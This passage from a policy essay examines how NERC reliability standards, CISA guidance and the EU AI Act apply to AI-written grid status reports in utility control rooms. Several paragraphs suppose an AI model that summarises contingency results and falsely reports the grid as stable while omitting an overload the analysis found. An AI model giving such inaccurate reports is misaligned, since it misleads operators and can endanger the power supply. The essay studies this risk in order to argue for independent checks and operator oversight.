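It is harder to say whether a summary of valid contingency results counts as an assessment. *Get Control of Yourself* (Ross and Hunter, 2020), an article from ReliabilityFirst, the regional body that audits utilities in Ohio and neighbouring states, describes the assessment as a person evaluating the output of the state estimator, contingency analysis and other sources. But NERC's definition doesn't mention a person, and the 2017 guidance accepts logs of valid contingency solutions every 30 minutes as evidence. Read literally, the guidance could allow results that nobody looked at, like those at the Imperial Irrigation District in 2011.

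Ross and Hunter's reading better fits the rule's purpose, which the NERC guidance describes as giving operators awareness of the grid's condition. The guidance also says that if another company performs the assessment, the operators must be able to see the results or receive alerts about problems. It would make little sense to require this of an outside company but not of a language model. The safest arrangement is for an operator to look at the programs' own results, whatever the AI has written about them, and record a conclusion.

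Ross and Hunter also argue that a utility should define what its operators are expected to review, as well as run the studies. They recommend documenting which failures the analysis leaves out and why, and having a process for finding the cause when a case does not solve. A utility that uses an AI report can add to that document a list of the statements an operator must check against the source.

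The 2017 guidance contains two concessions that become riskier with AI. One lets a utility use the absence of "estimator unavailable" alarms as evidence that the state estimator was available. Relying on an absence of alarms misled FirstEnergy, and a successful test result is much better evidence.

The guidance also allows a utility to reuse an earlier assessment if the grid has not changed significantly, provided it has defined "significant" and set a time limit. At 15:10 on the day of the blackout, a summary of the alarm list, which had stopped updating, could have justified keeping an assessment from before FirstEnergy lost its first main line. Fixed code should determine whether the grid has changed by comparing breaker positions and flows directly.

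### Who is accountable for a false report?

The standards place the duty on companies. Four kinds have to comply with TOP-001: balancing authorities, transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers. AI suppliers are not on NERC's list. The definition of an assessment allows a company to use outside services, but the transmission operator still has to "ensure" that the assessment takes place. A contract may let a utility recover money from its supplier after a false all-clear, but it probably wouldn't transfer the regulatory duty.

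The text does not settle how much blame belongs to a certified operator who believed the report. It is reasonable to blame mainly the utility if it approved the tool, trained its operators to use it and gave them no practical way to notice the omission, but to put more blame on an operator who ignored a must-carry warning on the screen. NERC's method of assigning causes in 2004 supports looking at both the company and the individual.

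Suppose a contingency program finds that losing one line would overload another, and the AI report omits this. TOP-001 requires the utility to start its plan for any breach of an operating limit "identified as part of its Real-time monitoring or Real-time Assessment". The better interpretation is that the program had identified the problem, though the utility might argue that no operator had. Otherwise, a utility could escape the duty by giving its operators a worse display.

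Investigating such a case depends on records, and NERC's standard for coordinators sets short minimum periods for keeping them. Coordinators must keep evidence about data quality and the alarm monitor for the current and previous calendar years, but operator logs and voice recordings for only 90 days and evidence about the quality of analysis for a rolling 30 days. The records that show how many failures the program solved could therefore be gone before an investigator asks for them to be kept. A utility should keep the records behind each AI report for at least the current and previous calendar years, the longest of these periods.

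### Guidance and law since 2024

In April 2024 NERC told the US Energy Department that AI could improve the analysis of operating data. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* suggests that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. NERC called this view preliminary, and its sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated material. Less experienced operators may also be the least likely to notice that a fluent AI status report is wrong.

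NERC's white paper of November 2024 is more cautious and recommends that the operator have the final say on AI-generated actions. It is guidance and creates no enforceable duty. The principle works well for a tool that proposes switching a line, because the operator can refuse. It offers less protection against a false all-clear, which proposes no action to refuse and gives the operator no reason to act.

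NERC has since turned to AI as a source of electricity demand. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a non-binding NERC guideline on large loads, which include data centres. NERC also planned to file mandatory standards on the subject with FERC by the end of 2026. They concern the power that computers draw from the grid, not AI tools in the control room.

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is also voluntary. Its four principles, as Wills summarizes them in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, are understanding AI, considering how to use it, governance, and oversight with failsafes. The agencies also advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial control systems. Whether a status report makes such a decision is a matter of interpretation. A report that only lists alarms does not, but one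 that declares the grid N-1 secure comes close, because operators may then stop looking for trouble.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York's regulators launched an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. The regulators are concerned that relying on these systems creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The audit does not set a standard for AI reports, but it could show how far control rooms already depend on them.

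The EU AI Act, which is binding, treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running the electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes these components as directly protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and gives a system that monitors water pressure as one example. By analogy, a tool that warns of a breach of N-1 security probably qualifies, while one that only groups minor alarms may not. A supplier might also try to use the Act's exception for some systems that do only preparatory work.

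The Act requires a supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A utility using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Utilities need to confirm the date in force. But a tool bought in late 2026 will probably still be in use at the end of 2027, so it makes sense to put the requirements in the contract now. A system already on the market before the duties apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and frequent model updates could soon cause such a change.

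### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for leaving the North American standards unchanged is that they already apply to any technology. A utility has to know the quality of its data, assess the grid every 30 minutes and act on what it finds, whether its operators read a wall map or an AI-written paragraph. A rule about today's language models might be out of date before FERC approved it. The utility is also responsible for the result, which gives it a reason to test its tools.

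The counterargument is that an AI report can mislead an operator even when every part of the monitoring system passes its check. Suppose the readings are valid and correctly flagged, the alarm processor is working, and the contingency program solves all 400 cases on time. The program finds that one failure would overload another line, but the AI model then writes, "The grid is stable and all lines are within their ratings." The company has met the data-quality, analysis and alarm rules, and its log shows a completed assessment. It breaches a duty only when it fails to act on the overload, after the operator has already believed the report.

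Both arguments are partly right. The current rules make it fairly clear that the utility is responsible, but they require nothing that would detect the misleading sentence in time. The 2003 blackout suggests that rules about results are not enough for this kind of failure, since NERC's policies at the time were already rules of that kind. The comparison isn't exact because those policies carried no legal penalties, but NERC did eventually add a specific requirement for an alarm monitor.

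A similar addition could close this gap without naming AI. It would require a check on any program that selects or rewords alarms or assessment results for operators, and a notification if the program's output omits or contradicts a critical result. The rule would cover badly written filters as well as language models.

Such a rule could take years if the previous standards are a guide. In the meantime, a utility can write the check into the procedures that TOP-010 already requires. Auditors could then ask for evidence that the utility performed the check, which would help enforce it but also give a cautious company a reason to leave it out. NERC could reduce this problem by endorsing an example procedure, as it did for assessments in 2017, because its compliance staff give deference to endorsed examples.
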